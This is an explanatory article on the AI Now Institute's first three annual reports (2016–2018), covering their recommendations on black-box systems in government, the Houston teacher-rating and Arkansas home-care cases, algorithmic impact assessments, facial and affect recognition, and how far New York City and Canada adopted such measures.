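# The AI Now Institute's Annual Report Recommendations, 2016–2018

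## What was AI Now, and what did its first three reports recommend?

The AI Now Institute is an American research organisation that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google, founded it at New York University (NYU) in 2017. Its first three annual reports came out in September 2016, October 2017 and December 2018, and made 28 recommendations, eight in the first report and ten in each of the others. The best known was that core public agencies, such as those in charge of criminal justice and welfare, should stop using "black box" systems. The reports came out years before ChatGPT and mostly concern simpler systems, such as risk scores for defendants, formulas that set disability benefits, and cameras that match faces.

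The institute grew out of the first AI Now Symposium, which Crawford and Whittaker chaired on 7 July 2016. They organised it with the Obama White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy and National Economic Council, and with NYU's Information Law Institute. It was one event in a White House initiative on preparing for the future of AI. According to the AI Now Institute, 100 experts spent a day privately discussing inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare, then joined a free public evening programme. The 2016 report summarised the experts' discussions and added recommendations.

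The organisers, then still called the AI Now Initiative, held a second symposium at the MIT Media Lab in 2017, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2017 Symposium* (2017). The institute formally launched at NYU on 15 November, about a month after the second report. NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* lists backing from six of the university's schools, a partnership with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and an advisory board that included a justice of the California Supreme Court. The founders kept their industry jobs. The 2018 report lists their affiliations with Google and Microsoft, and it criticises Google at some length for its military drone work and its plans for a censored search engine in China.

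The AI Now Institute has operated since mid-2022 as an independent non-profit that takes no corporate money. As of 2026, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West run it, and Whittaker is chief advisor.

### Automated decision systems and black boxes

*AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017) uses "AI" broadly, for everything from early rule-based programs to deep neural networks, and the 2018 report keeps the same definition. The recommendations therefore cover a fixed formula that a state agency uses to allocate hours of home care, even if the formula doesn't learn from data.

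Most of the demands on government concern automated decision systems. Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018), in *AI Now Report 2018*, describe these as systems that seek to "aid or replace" decision-making. The word "aid" means the definition covers a program that gives a judge a risk score, even though the judge still makes the ruling. Rashida Richardson, one of the 2018 authors, later gave examples of systems that determine who loses food subsidies, how much healthcare benefit a person gets and who is likely to be the victim of a crime. Richardson (2021), in *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems*, argued that existing laws and regulations define the term badly and so miss how agencies use the software in practice.

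The definition of the term matters because a law that covers only software that decides with no human involved excludes nearly every risk score, while a law that covers anything that informs a decision may include an ordinary spreadsheet. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), AI Now's framework for public agencies, made defining the term the first job in any assessment and listed drawing boundaries around a system as a separate challenge.

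In computer science, "black box" tends to mean a model too complicated for anyone to follow. The AI Now Institute's *AI Experts Want to End Black Box Algorithms in Government* uses the term more broadly, for a system opaque to outside scrutiny. The 2017 recommendation includes pre-trained models, systems licensed from vendors and processes that an agency built in-house, whenever nobody has reviewed or validated them. By this definition, even a simple formula can be a black box, and a complex one might stop being one, or at least become much less of one, if the agency opens it to testing. Crawford thought vendors might not have to give up their code for this, since it can be possible to disclose how a system works and performs without it.

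### 2016: research, access and professional codes

AI Now's first list of recommendations, in *The AI Now Report* (2016), pairs eight problems with eight remedies but rarely says who should carry them out. The institute says the recommendations are meant for people who produce, use, govern or assess AI. That covers nearly everyone with a stake in it, so readers often have to infer who should act on each one.

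The most substantial recommendation is for research into measuring how accurate and fair a system is, both during design and in use. It also includes ways to notify people when software has judged them, correct its errors and let them contest the result. A related recommendation is for research into the wider social and economic effects of AI, with methods that government agencies could build into their own investigations and enforcement. Both are addressed primarily to research funders.

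One recommendation, addressed to the US government, is to clarify that neither the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, nor the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts research into AI accountability. The concern is presumably that researchers testing whether a website discriminates may need to open fake accounts, which breaks the site's terms of use, and a prosecutor could conceivably treat that as a crime. In *Sandvig v. Sessions*, the ACLU challenged the anti-hacking law over this kind of research.

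The other five are broader:

- Those who control datasets, computing power and training should widen access to them, above all for people who have little now.
- Labour policymakers should update fair-labour standards for workplaces where software manages people, and look into other ways of distributing income.
- Developers should design systems together with the communities those systems will affect.
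- The AI field should become more diverse and support research that crosses disciplines.
- Professional bodies for computing should update their codes of ethics, as should professions such as medicine that are taking up AI, and computer science degrees should include ethics and civil rights.

The list includes no recommendation that anyone stop doing something. This may be partly because the report followed a meeting held jointly with the White House. According to the report, the recommendations do not reflect the views of any particular participant.

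### 2017: stop, test and monitor

The second list is much blunter than the first and is clearly the institute's own. Campolo and colleagues say that it reflects the institute's views and research, and they thank the symposium's experts only for informing those views.

1. Core public agencies should stop using black-box systems. At a minimum, they should open what they use to public auditing, testing and review.
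2. Companies should run rigorous trials before they release a system, to make sure that it will not amplify biases and errors, and should publish their methods, assumptions and results.
3. Companies should go on monitoring a system after release, across different communities. Where the stakes are high, the experience of marginalised groups should take priority.
4. Researchers and policymakers should pay more attention to AI that hires, manages and monitors workers, and to what it does to labour rights.
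5. The field (the authors name nobody more specific) should develop standards for tracking where training data comes from and how people use it. Social scientists should examine existing datasets for blind spots.
6. Researchers who work on bias should draw on other disciplines, because a one-time technical "fix" risks oversimplifying a social problem.
7. Somebody, again unnamed, should write strong standards for auditing AI systems in everyday use.
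8. Companies, universities and conferences should release data on how many women, minorities and members of other marginalised groups take part in AI research.
9. The AI industry should hire experts from outside computer science and engineering, and give them the power to make decisions.
10. Those who write ethical codes for AI should back them with oversight and accountability.

The first demand is stricter in some versions than in others. The report recommends that agencies "no longer" use such systems, while the AI Now Institute (2017) wrote in its press release that they should "immediately cease" using them. Whittaker, quoted in the same release, said agencies should stop until methods exist for ensuring basic safety and fairness. This moratorium fits the rest of the list best, because the seventh recommendation calls for those same methods.

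The second recommendation fits awkwardly with the seventh, because companies were to run rigorous trials before anyone had agreed what a rigorous trial was. The AI Now Institute's *Let’s begin by removing ‘black box’ algorithms from core public agencies* acknowledges that the industry lacked standardised methods for testing and auditing. The same post also gives a reason for not waiting. A study at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center had observed that an AI system for triaging pneumonia patients was missing a major risk factor for severe complications, a flaw worth catching before release even without an agreed standard. The request that companies publish their methods and assumptions also looks like a partial answer, since outsiders could then at least judge how good the trial was.

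### 2018: regulators, workers and supply chains

By December 2018 the institute had a larger staff and a good deal more to be angry about. Its third list runs as follows.

1. Governments should regulate AI sector by sector, by giving existing agencies more power to oversee, audit and monitor it in their own fields.
2. Governments should regulate facial recognition stringently, and with it affect recognition, meaning software that claims to read feelings or personality from a face. Communities should have the right to reject both.
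3. AI companies should put ordinary employees on their boards, set up external ethics advisory boards and let independent experts audit key systems and publish what they find.
4. Companies that sell AI to government should waive trade secrecy, the legal right to keep their software confidential, wherever it prevents a full audit. Public buyers should demand the waiver before they sign.
5. Technology companies should protect conscientious objectors, whistleblowers and employees who organise. Workers should know what they are working on and be able to refuse it without retaliation.
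6. Consumer protection agencies should apply truth-in-advertising laws to AI products.
7. Technology companies should deal with exclusion and discrimination in their own workplaces, end unequal pay and be open about hiring and retention.
8. Anyone who wants accountable AI, with no addressee named, needs an account of the "full stack supply chain": the data, models and other components of a system, and also its energy use and the labour behind it.
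9. Funders, whom the authors likewise leave unnamed, should put more money into litigation, labour organising and community participation.
10. University AI programmes should expand beyond computer science and engineering.

For the first item, Whittaker and colleagues had two American agencies in mind as models, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. They argued that health, education, criminal justice and welfare each have their own history, rules and hazards, and that a national AI safety body would struggle to master them all. They say the report deals mainly with the United States because the institute's expertise lay there and several of the largest AI companies are based there. They also discuss surveillance in China and Venezuela and child-welfare software in New Zealand, but readers outside the United States have to adapt several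 of the remedies to their own institutions.

The worker protections come out of the year's events. Google employees had forced their company to let a Pentagon drone contract lapse. In early November, 20,000 of them walked out over its handling of sexual harassment and discrimination, among other things. The organisers' five demands included an employee representative on the board and an end to inequity in pay and opportunity. Both appear a month later in the third and seventh items of the institute's list. In this respect the report is partly a document of the tech workers' movement, as the institute acknowledges when it describes a coalition of researchers, civil society and organisers.

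The recommendation on advertising also responded to a scandal. Internal IBM documents showed that the company's Watson for Oncology system had recommended "unsafe and incorrect" cancer treatments while hospitals in several countries were already testing it. Existing law seems well suited to such problems, because a consumer protection agency can ask the seller for evidence that a model does what the advertisement promises, even if the agency does not understand how the model works.

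The supply-chain recommendation is the hardest to assess. It draws on *Anatomy of an AI System*, a project in which Crawford and Vladan Joler traced one Amazon Echo speaker from lithium mines in Bolivia, through workers in southeast Asia who build training datasets, to electronic waste in Ghana, Pakistan and China. Whittaker and colleagues also cite a United Nations survey of 3,500 people in 75 countries who do small paid tasks online, many of whom earned less than their local minimum wage. They call a full account of all this necessary for more responsible auditing. For training data that is clearly right, since an auditor who can't find out where the data came from will miss a lot. It is less clear how knowing about lithium mining would help an auditor judge whether a bail score treats defendants fairly. The recommendation combines two aims, better audits and an honest account of how AI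 harms workers and the environment, and someone could accept either without the other.

### How the demands changed

The three lists overlap a great deal, but in 2016 AI Now mostly called for research. By 2018, four of its ten recommendations called for action by companies and three for action by public authorities with legal powers.

AI Now's recommendations on fairness testing, for example, changed each year. In 2016 it asked for research into how to measure fairness. In 2017 it asked companies to test their products before release and monitor them afterwards. In 2018 it asked for sector agencies that could do the auditing themselves.

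This is partly because the 2016 request was met, and the result disappointed the people who had made it. Whittaker and colleagues recall that fairness formulas and "debiasing" toolkits were rare when the first report came out. Two years later, IBM was giving away a toolkit with nine bias-reducing algorithms, and Google, Microsoft and Facebook had built their own tools. But researchers had also found that the formulas conflict. One common definition of fairness, calibration, requires a given score to mean the same thing for every group. For example, among defendants with the same risk score, the same share of each group should go on to reoffend. Another definition, classification parity, requires the system to make mistakes at the same rate in every group. A system can satisfy both definitions only in highly constrained cases.

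Suppose that 50 of 100 defendants in group A will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B. A calibrated tool sorts everyone into high and low risk, so that in both groups 60% of the high-risk people and 10% of the low-risk people reoffend. To produce these rates, the tool must rate 80 people in group A as high risk, but only 20 in group B. It wrongly flags 32 of the 50 people in group A who would not have reoffended, or 64%, compared with 8 of 80 in group B, or 10%. So even though a high-risk rating means the same thing for both groups, people who would not have reoffended are more than six times as likely to receive one in group A.

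Which of these matters more is a political decision that further measurement can't settle. Whittaker and colleagues still thought fairness metrics were useful for informing that discussion. They objected to letting a company announce that it had "solved" bias by passing one of them, and pointed out that a perfectly even-handed crime forecast is still unfair if the police use it to harass a neighbourhood. If they are right, that is a decent reason to involve a public body, though it doesn't by itself show that the body should be a sector regulator.

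In 2017 the institute asked for strong auditing standards, but by 2018 it doubted that any general AI standard or certification could work across all contexts. It was also sceptical of a new certification programme from the IEEE, the engineers' professional body. The two positions are compatible if each sector writes its own standards, but the institute did not specify this in its 2017 recommendations.

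Other recommendations also became more demanding. In 2016, AI Now asked for outside researchers to be protected from hacking and copyright law. By 2018, this had become a demand that vendors give up trade secrecy in public contracts, which AI Now presented as going further than the earlier request. A 2017 request for records of training datasets was expanded to cover the full supply chain. On diversity, AI Now moved from a general wish in 2016 to a call for published figures in 2017 and for equal pay in 2018. By then, Whittaker and colleagues could cite an estimate that women made up 12% of contributors to the three leading machine-learning conferences, but no reliable data on race.

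The 2016 recommendations included wider access to data and computing power, and new thinking about how to distribute income if machines took over routine work. Neither is among the recommendations of 2017 or 2018. Campolo and colleagues mentioned universal basic income in the body of their report, but said it needed much more study.

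## Which uses of AI did the reports want stopped or restricted, and why?

AI Now objected to government use of black-box AI systems mainly because people can't contest a decision that nobody can explain to them. It also wanted governments to restrict software that identifies people by their faces or claims to read their emotions. It argued that this software gives police and employers too much power, and that some of it doesn't work.

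### A ban or a condition of use?

The 2017 recommendation on black boxes sets two different standards. Core public agencies should "no longer use" such systems, which reads as a ban, but "at a minimum" they should open them to outside audits and hold them to accountability standards. The second standard reads as a condition for continued use, since it would make little sense if agencies had already stopped using the systems.

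An agency could comply with the ban by withdrawing the system or by getting it reviewed, since AI Now counted a system as a black box when nobody had reviewed or validated it. The condition is easier to meet than the ban, because an agency could publish the documentation, invite testers and keep using the system even if no tester ever came. AI Now didn't specify in the recommendation what an agency should do if a review went badly, though presumably it expected the agency to fix or drop the system.

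Within six months, the institute had settled on something like the milder reading. Reisman and colleagues wrote that it had called for an end to "unaudited" black boxes, although the original recommendation doesn't use the word "unaudited". The AI Now Institute had also compared AI with new drugs, which must go through trials before release and monitoring afterwards. This comparison supports testing each product and keeping it off the market until it has been tested.

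Two of the institute's most important examples were a statistical model for rating teachers and a formula for allocating home care. Neither used deep learning, the technique behind modern image recognition. These examples are hard to reconcile with some readers' view that the institute was objecting to complexity. Nextgov's *If the US Government Can’t Explain AI’s Decisions It Shouldn’t Use It*, for instance, reported that the authors were mostly referring to deep learning.

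### The Houston teachers

The argument against black boxes is fundamentally legal. An American government body can't take away someone's job or benefits without giving reasons and a chance to answer them. If neither the person nor the official at the hearing can find out how a program reached its result, the hearing gives the person little protection.

From 2011 the Houston school district rated many of its teachers partly with EVAAS, a model owned by the software company SAS. The model compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the state average. The difference, divided by its standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty), put the teacher in one of five bands, the lowest being for scores below −2. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

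Nine teachers and their union sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that SAS kept its code secret even from the district, which neither checked the scores nor hired anyone to do so. The teachers could not recalculate their own scores, and neither could their expert witness, who had seen far more of the code than any teacher could. The district had told teachers that correcting one person's data would mean paying to rerun the whole analysis, and might change everyone else's scores.

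The judge relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. An appeals court had ruled that due process entitled the controllers to test the samples for themselves. The judge thought teachers were entitled to check their scores for the same reason.

Whittaker and colleagues write that "not a single employee" of the district could explain or replicate the scores. The opinion doesn't contain that finding, though it comes close, since the district lacked the information needed to do either. Nextgov is less accurate, reporting that a circuit court ruled that the software violated the teachers' rights. A magistrate judge actually refused to dismiss one claim before trial and dismissed the other three.

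One of the dismissed claims was that the scores measured teaching too poorly to be a rational basis for firing anyone. Education Week (2017) gave this claim some support, reporting that the method put teachers of English-language learners and of high-achieving students at risk of lower scores. But the judge held that the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". The surviving claim was about whether teachers could check how their scores were calculated, and it didn't depend on how well the scores measured teaching.

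The two sides then settled. Whittaker and colleagues say the district agreed to abandon the system, although it had already told the court that it ended its contract with SAS in 2016. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement effectively ended the use of such scores to fire Houston teachers, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

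### Home care in Arkansas

Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair. After she moved to Arkansas in 2008, a nurse allotted her 56 hours of home care a week, the programme's maximum, according to RealClearHealth's *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care?* (2018). In 2016 an assessor arrived with new software on a laptop, and it allotted her 32 hours. Whittaker and colleagues say she was given no explanation and no chance to discuss the result.

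Other people's hours were cut too. Davis reports in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* that Bradley Ledgerwood, who also has cerebral palsy and sued the state, had his assessed hours reduced from 56 to 32, as hers were. The computer program allotted Ethel Jacobs, a woman of about 90 with Alzheimer's disease, 35 hours instead of 46. In *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit said that almost half of the programme's beneficiaries lost services after the switch.

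Whittaker and colleagues write that Legal Aid of Arkansas eventually won a ruling that the new allocation programme was "erroneous and unconstitutional". The rulings were narrower than that:

- In November 2016 the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, in *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), found for Jacobs on notice, meaning that the state had not properly explained the cut. It found for the state on whether the programme had ascertainable standards. The judge ordered the state to write notices in plain terms, with specific references to the method and to the person's health.
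- In 2017 Ledgerwood and six others argued in a state court that the government had not properly told the public about the algorithm before adopting it. They alleged an average cut of 43%. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting their hours, as Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) summarises.
- In May 2018 a county judge agreed with them and barred the state from using the formula until it had announced rules for it, the Associated Press (2018) reported. The state then adopted an emergency rule and carried on. The Arkansas Supreme Court allowed this by five votes to two, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.
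- By April 2019 the state had adopted a new rule by the proper procedure and the injunction was gone, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). A different assessment tool, also with an algorithm, had come into use that January.

The judges in these rulings objected to how the state had explained and introduced the formula, but none struck down the formula itself. The two cases support AI Now's auditing condition better than its ban, because Arkansas could keep using an algorithm once it had followed the right procedure. Houston ended up with something closer to a ban, but only because the district couldn't find a vendor that would open its system.

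### Why vendors should waive trade secrecy

The Houston judge, who did not order SAS to publish anything, wrote that if an agency makes high-stakes decisions with a secret algorithm and the secrecy denies people due process, the remedy is to overturn the agency's policy and leave the trade secrets alone. An agency that buys a secret system therefore risks having to stop using it.

The 2018 report demanded that vendors waive trade secrecy before an agency signs a contract, when the buyer has the most bargaining power. MuckRock's *AI Now report urges government, industry, and public work together* quotes the institute's reason, which is that governments must be able to explain decisions about people's healthcare, housing and jobs.

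A waiver by vendors wouldn't cover every secret system. Idaho built its own formula for home-care budgets, and around 2011 some people's funds fell by as much as 42%. When they asked why, the state refused to disclose the formula and called it a trade secret, according to *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, published by IHPI, a health policy institute at the University of Michigan. After the ACLU sued, it emerged that the state had started with deeply flawed data, thrown most of it away and built the tool on what was left. This is probably a stronger case for auditing than either of AI Now's own, since an outside reviewer could have caught the problem before anyone lost care.

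### How an algorithmic impact assessment works

AI Now's algorithmic impact assessment, published in April 2018, was a procedure for opening up systems before anyone had to sue. It goes roughly like this:

1. The agency starts its review before it commits to a system, even if the system is free. Palantir, a data analysis company, had given its software to the New Orleans police, which made it less visible to the city council.
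2. The agency publishes its definition of an automated decision system. It then describes each system it has or wants, including the purpose, reach, rules for internal use and timetable.
3. The agency assesses the system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to the communities it affects, and sets out what it will do about them.
4. The agency publishes a plan for giving outside researchers access once the system is running.
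5. The public comments, either on everything at once or on each part in turn.
6. People can challenge the agency if it hides a system or lets a vendor claim too much secrecy. If the agency still hasn't fixed the problem after the comment period, they can go to an oversight body or a court, as Litman-Navarro, in *How to Create Socially Responsible Algorithms, According to A.I. Institute*, explains.
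7. The agency repeats the assessment at intervals while it uses the system.

Reisman and colleagues modelled their proposal on the environmental impact statement, which American federal agencies write when an action may affect the environment. They admit that these statements have not solved environmental degradation, but think the statements have made agencies take the environment more seriously. They contrast their proposal with the European Union's data protection assessments, which organisations do not have to publish and in which outside researchers have no role.

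The obvious weakness is that the agency writes the definition, assesses its own system and decides how to organise the comments, and an agency hoping to save money has a reason to be lenient. Outside researchers and legal challenges are meant to make up for this, but both cost money, and Reisman and colleagues list funding as a difficulty. Publicity alone can be enough to end an arrangement, as when the New Orleans mayor's office declined to renew its own with Palantir after the press revealed it. Arkansas is less encouraging, because the state eventually gave proper notice and continued to allocate care by algorithm.

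### Objections to the black-box argument

An agency can fix secrecy by publishing its formula, but if the model is too complicated to follow, publishing it won't help someone like Dobbs much. The agency then needs a simpler model or good evidence that the complicated one works. AI Now's broad definition of a black box makes it easy to miss this difference between secrecy and complexity. An agency could use a very complex model under a rule that every system must be open to testing, but not under a rule that every affected person must be able to follow the calculation.

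Richard Eppink, the ACLU lawyer in the Idaho case, takes a view close to the second rule. He argues that a system too complex to explain to the people it affects isn't doing its job. Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who develops systems for allocating care, finds that argument strange. He agrees that most people couldn't easily understand his algorithm, but doesn't see that as a problem. "My washing machine isn't simple," he told the reporter in the article IHPI published. He argues that a more complex system can capture people's needs in more detail, and that at some point the public has to trust the experts.

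Eppink's argument seems stronger, at least for benefits. The owner of a washing machine can see whether the clothes are clean, and can buy another machine if they aren't. Someone whose care hours fall by 24 a week can see that the result is bad for her, but she can't tell whether the program made a mistake. Fries conceded that Arkansas had handled the change badly. He had recommended that states let existing recipients keep their hours or have them cut gradually, and that staff have some room to adjust the results. Arkansas could therefore have avoided some of the harm without making the algorithm easier to understand.

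Human decisions can be opaque too. Arkansas officials said that the old system, in which nurses used their own judgement, was prone to favouritism, though recipients pointed out that the state had little evidence of this. When Legal Aid proposed going back to nurses' discretion, an official at the federal Medicaid agency wrote that the agency would not approve such a "subjective methodology", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

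According to the AI Now Institute, Crawford argued that algorithmic decisions should come with due process protections equivalent to those for human decisions. That standard is sensible but weaker than a ban, and it gives no reason to prefer a nurse who can't explain her decision to a formula that the state can't explain. Whittaker and colleagues also argue from scale. One flawed system can affect everyone in the state, while a biased nurse affects the people she visits.

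Requiring openness might also lead vendors to withdraw useful products. In Houston, the teachers' own expert accepted that there was pretty good evidence linking EVAAS scores to a teacher's effect on test results. If SAS would rather lose a customer than reveal its code, the district loses a tool of some value. One reply is Crawford's suggestion that vendors could disclose performance but not code.

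This works well when an agency is deciding whether to buy a system, but less well when a person is contesting a decision. The Houston district had given teachers a general description of the method, but the judge said that wasn't enough because a teacher needed to be able to find an error in her own score. A model could be accurate on average and still have the wrong students listed under one teacher's name. As a compromise, an independent expert could recalculate disputed scores in confidence. AI Now's waiver goes further, since it covers any legal claim that prevents a full audit.

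### Facial recognition

In 2018 AI Now recommended national laws on facial recognition with strong oversight, clear limits and public transparency, but not a ban. It also wanted communities to have the right to refuse the technology in both public and private settings, and said that telling people about the cameras would not be enough. The recommendation leaves open who would exercise the right to refuse. This is a serious gap, because a camera in a shopping street films people from all over a city, and they may disagree about whether to refuse it.

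Whittaker and colleagues reported that others had gone further and wanted facial recognition banned outright. The scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger called it a tool for oppression, and Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts argued that it fundamentally changes the balance of power between people and government. AI Now had joined the ACLU and more than 30 other groups in asking Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to government agencies. In the body of the 2018 report, Whittaker and colleagues also say that policymakers should not, at that point, be funding or extending the use of facial and affect recognition in public spaces. This amounts to a call for a pause, although it isn't in the list of recommendations.

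The reports objected to facial recognition partly because of surveillance. People can't easily change their faces, so they can't opt out, and once software has identified someone, it can link the face to a credit score or criminal record. Amazon had helped the Washington County sheriff's department build an app that compared faces with at least 300,000 mugshots. No federal law set standards for these uses.

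The other part was about errors. Researchers at the ACLU and the University of California, Berkeley, used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photographs of members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members. Whittaker and colleagues give the error rate as nearly 40% for non-white members and 5% for white members.

The 40% figure can't be an error rate. Congress had roughly 100 non-white members at the time, so a 40% error rate would have produced about 40 false matches among them, but the entire test produced only 28. More likely, non-white members accounted for nearly 40% of the false matches, or 11 of the 28. The error rate would then be about 11% for non-white members and 4% for white members, which is still a large disparity, though based on few errors.

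Amazon responded that an unrepresentative database of faces can skew the results. Whittaker and colleagues replied that police databases are unlikely to be representative, given the history of racial bias in criminal justice. They also cited other studies in which facial recognition worked better on lighter-skinned people and on men.

Errors like these can't justify a permanent ban, because companies may fix them. But fixing them would strengthen the surveillance argument, since more accurate software makes it easier for police to follow anyone through a city.

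### Affect recognition

Affect recognition has a more basic problem than facial recognition, because the link between a person's facial expression and their feelings, or even their personality, may not be reliable enough for any software to use. Facial recognition at least deals with a question that has a definite answer, which is whether two photographs show the same person.

Much emotion-recognition technology draws on the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory that people everywhere share a small set of basic emotions, such as anger, fear and happiness, and show them with the same facial expressions. Software could learn to identify emotions from faces if this were true, but other psychologists and anthropologists have heavily criticised the theory. Lisa Feldman Barrett and her colleagues argue that these rigid categories are no longer tenable, and newer research gives context and culture a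 larger role. Someone may scowl in concentration, or smile at an interviewer out of nerves. If the same expression can accompany different feelings, more training data would not solve the problem. The AI Now Institute's *The Growing Pushback Against Harmful AI* (2019) cites a survey by Barrett as showing that the technology has no reliable scientific foundation.

Whittaker and colleagues are inconsistent about how settled the science is. They call affect recognition "debunked pseudoscience" in their summary, but say in the body of the report that its foundations remain controversial among psychologists. The milder claim is enough for their purposes, because an employer who rejects applicants because of their facial expressions should have good evidence that the method works, and an unresolved scientific dispute doesn't provide it.

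Companies and universities were already interested in systems that read people's emotions. The University of St. Thomas in Minnesota looked at one that would watch students through a webcam and report their emotional state to the teacher. Whittaker and colleagues asked how a student could contest such a reading, the same due process worry they had about Dobbs. They also saw a revival of physiognomy, the pseudoscience of judging character from faces, which nineteenth-century scientists had used to justify racism.

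A year later, *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019) did ask regulators to ban affect recognition in important decisions about people's lives, and asked companies to stop deploying it in the meantime. The institute's examples were hiring, insurance pricing, and assessments of patients' pain and students' performance. A company could presumably still use the software to see how an audience reacts to an advertisement. According to The Next Web, the report also asked governments and businesses to halt all use of facial recognition in sensitive contexts.

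## How far have governments and companies done what the reports asked?

Governments have followed some of AI Now's recommendations, mostly the milder ones. Several now require agencies to assess automated decision systems, but hardly any forbid agencies from using black-box systems. The European Union has gone furthest on affect recognition, which it bans at work and in schools. Companies have promised outside audits, but mainly for dangers that AI Now barely mentioned in its recommendations.

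It is harder to tell whether AI Now caused any of this. The evidence for its influence comes in three grades:

- **Citation:** an official text credits AI Now for a rule.
- **Participation:** AI Now's staff sat on the body responsible or advised it.
- **Resemblance:** the measure looks like a recommendation, but nothing else connects the two.

A measure's resemblance to a recommendation is weak evidence that the reports influenced it, because the ACLU and many others were asking for similar things. None of the measures below cites the reports. AI Now took part in the work on two of them, and its staff disowned the result of one.

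### New York City's task force

In August 2017 James Vacca, a New York City councillor, introduced a bill on the software that city agencies used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. He had been unable to answer constituents' questions about its results. The bill would have required agencies to publish the source code and let the public test the software.

The bill was stricter than AI Now's minimum demand. The AI Now Institute (2017) announced its recommendation on black boxes on 18 October, two days after the council's hearing on the bill, so the recommendation can't have inspired the bill. The institute did have a part in what followed.

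*Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), AI Now's dissenting account, describes how the bill was narrowed. City officials said that publishing code would create security risks and help people game the systems. A later draft would have required a public list of systems, the purpose of each, and either a plan for releasing technical information or a statement of why the city couldn't. The final version dropped every disclosure requirement and only created a task force to make recommendations. The council passed it 47–0, and it became law in January 2018 without the mayor's signature.

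Whittaker was a member of the task force, so the case belongs in the participation grade. The official report by the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) also thanks AI Now for its comments but doesn't credit the institute with any particular recommendation. The task force had little power, because the law didn't require the city to follow its advice or disclose proprietary information. AI Now was asking for close to the opposite. In its comments, the AI Now Institute (2019) complained that vendors used broad proprietary claims to obstruct scrutiny, often without evidence that an inspection would harm them competitively.

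The members spent much of their time on what counted as an automated decision system. The law's definition was very broad, covering any computerised algorithm used "to make or assist in making decisions". In April 2019, eleven months after the mayor announced the task force, its chairs told the council that the members had not agreed on a definition or reviewed a single city system, and that the city didn't plan to list its systems. AI Now then published its own chart of known systems, compiled from press reports and public documents.

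The final report, published in November 2019, recommended a central office to set policy, guidelines for deciding which systems to look at first, more staff and training for agencies, and more public education. Mayor Bill de Blasio created the post of algorithms officer at the same time. Whittaker told WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force* (2019) that the report "could have been written without a task force". Richardson dismissed the new post as a way for the city to look as though it had acted, according to Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019). Julia Stoyanovich, another member from outside government, was more positive and said managing these systems was difficult.

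The official report supports much of Whittaker and Richardson's criticism, though they were hardly neutral. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force says it collected more than 400 recommendations, that reaching consensus sometimes meant choosing a general recommendation over a specific one, and that the legal definition was too broad to work with. The two accounts disagree about public engagement. The official one lists six community sessions, while AI Now's lists three, plus a meeting with a tenants' association, and says the task force's website never gave details of the sessions.

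AI Now's alternative, written with a coalition of other groups, is much more specific. Richardson and her contributors wanted agencies to explain a decision within 20 days of a request, or within five business days for critical matters such as benefits. Vendors would have to hand over records of their data, testing and marketing claims. Agencies could exempt trivial spreadsheets, but they would have to list the exemptions publicly and give reasons, and people could challenge them.

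The coalition also proposed a test for discrimination, which it worded badly. It said an agency should not use a system that affects a protected group at a rate that "varies by four-fifths or more", unless the agency explains publicly why the system is necessary and why no less discriminatory alternative exists. American employment regulators use a different four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate is suspect if it falls below 80% of the highest group's rate. If the highest approval rate is 50%, the employment rule flags any group below 40%. The coalition presumably meant the same rule, but its version, read literally, flags only groups at 10% or less.

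If a system caused harm, the agency would have to stop using it at once, provided a comparable manual process existed. If stopping would do more harm, the agency could keep using the system while redesigning it with the people affected. By 2019, AI Now was prepared to let agencies keep a harmful system temporarily, a softer position than "immediately cease".

The city eventually got its list through Local Law 35 of 2022, which requires yearly reporting on the algorithmic tools that agencies use. But in August 2026 a state audit found that the city had only partially implemented recommendations from 2023 on how government should use AI, according to *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (McDonough, 2026).

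The city also regulates employers' use of automated hiring tools. Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers to commission a bias audit before using such a tool, to publish a summary of the audit and to notify candidates. This resembles AI Now's 2017 request that companies test systems and publish the results, and hiring was one of the areas that most concerned the institute.

The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) still describes enacted AI laws across the country as limited in number and reach. It calls traditional AI more transparent than the "black box" models behind chatbots. If the term is used that way, the Houston and Arkansas systems would probably not be black boxes.

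### Canada and the US federal government

Canada came closer to the procedure AI Now recommended. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and covers federal systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Before using one, a department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which scores the system's likely effects from I to IV. The department must publish the result.

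The duties increase with the score. At the lowest level, the department can let the software decide and can give a general explanation. Higher levels require outside peer review and fuller explanations, and at levels III and IV a human has to make the final decision. The department must also tell people that it is using automation and keep the right to access and test proprietary software.

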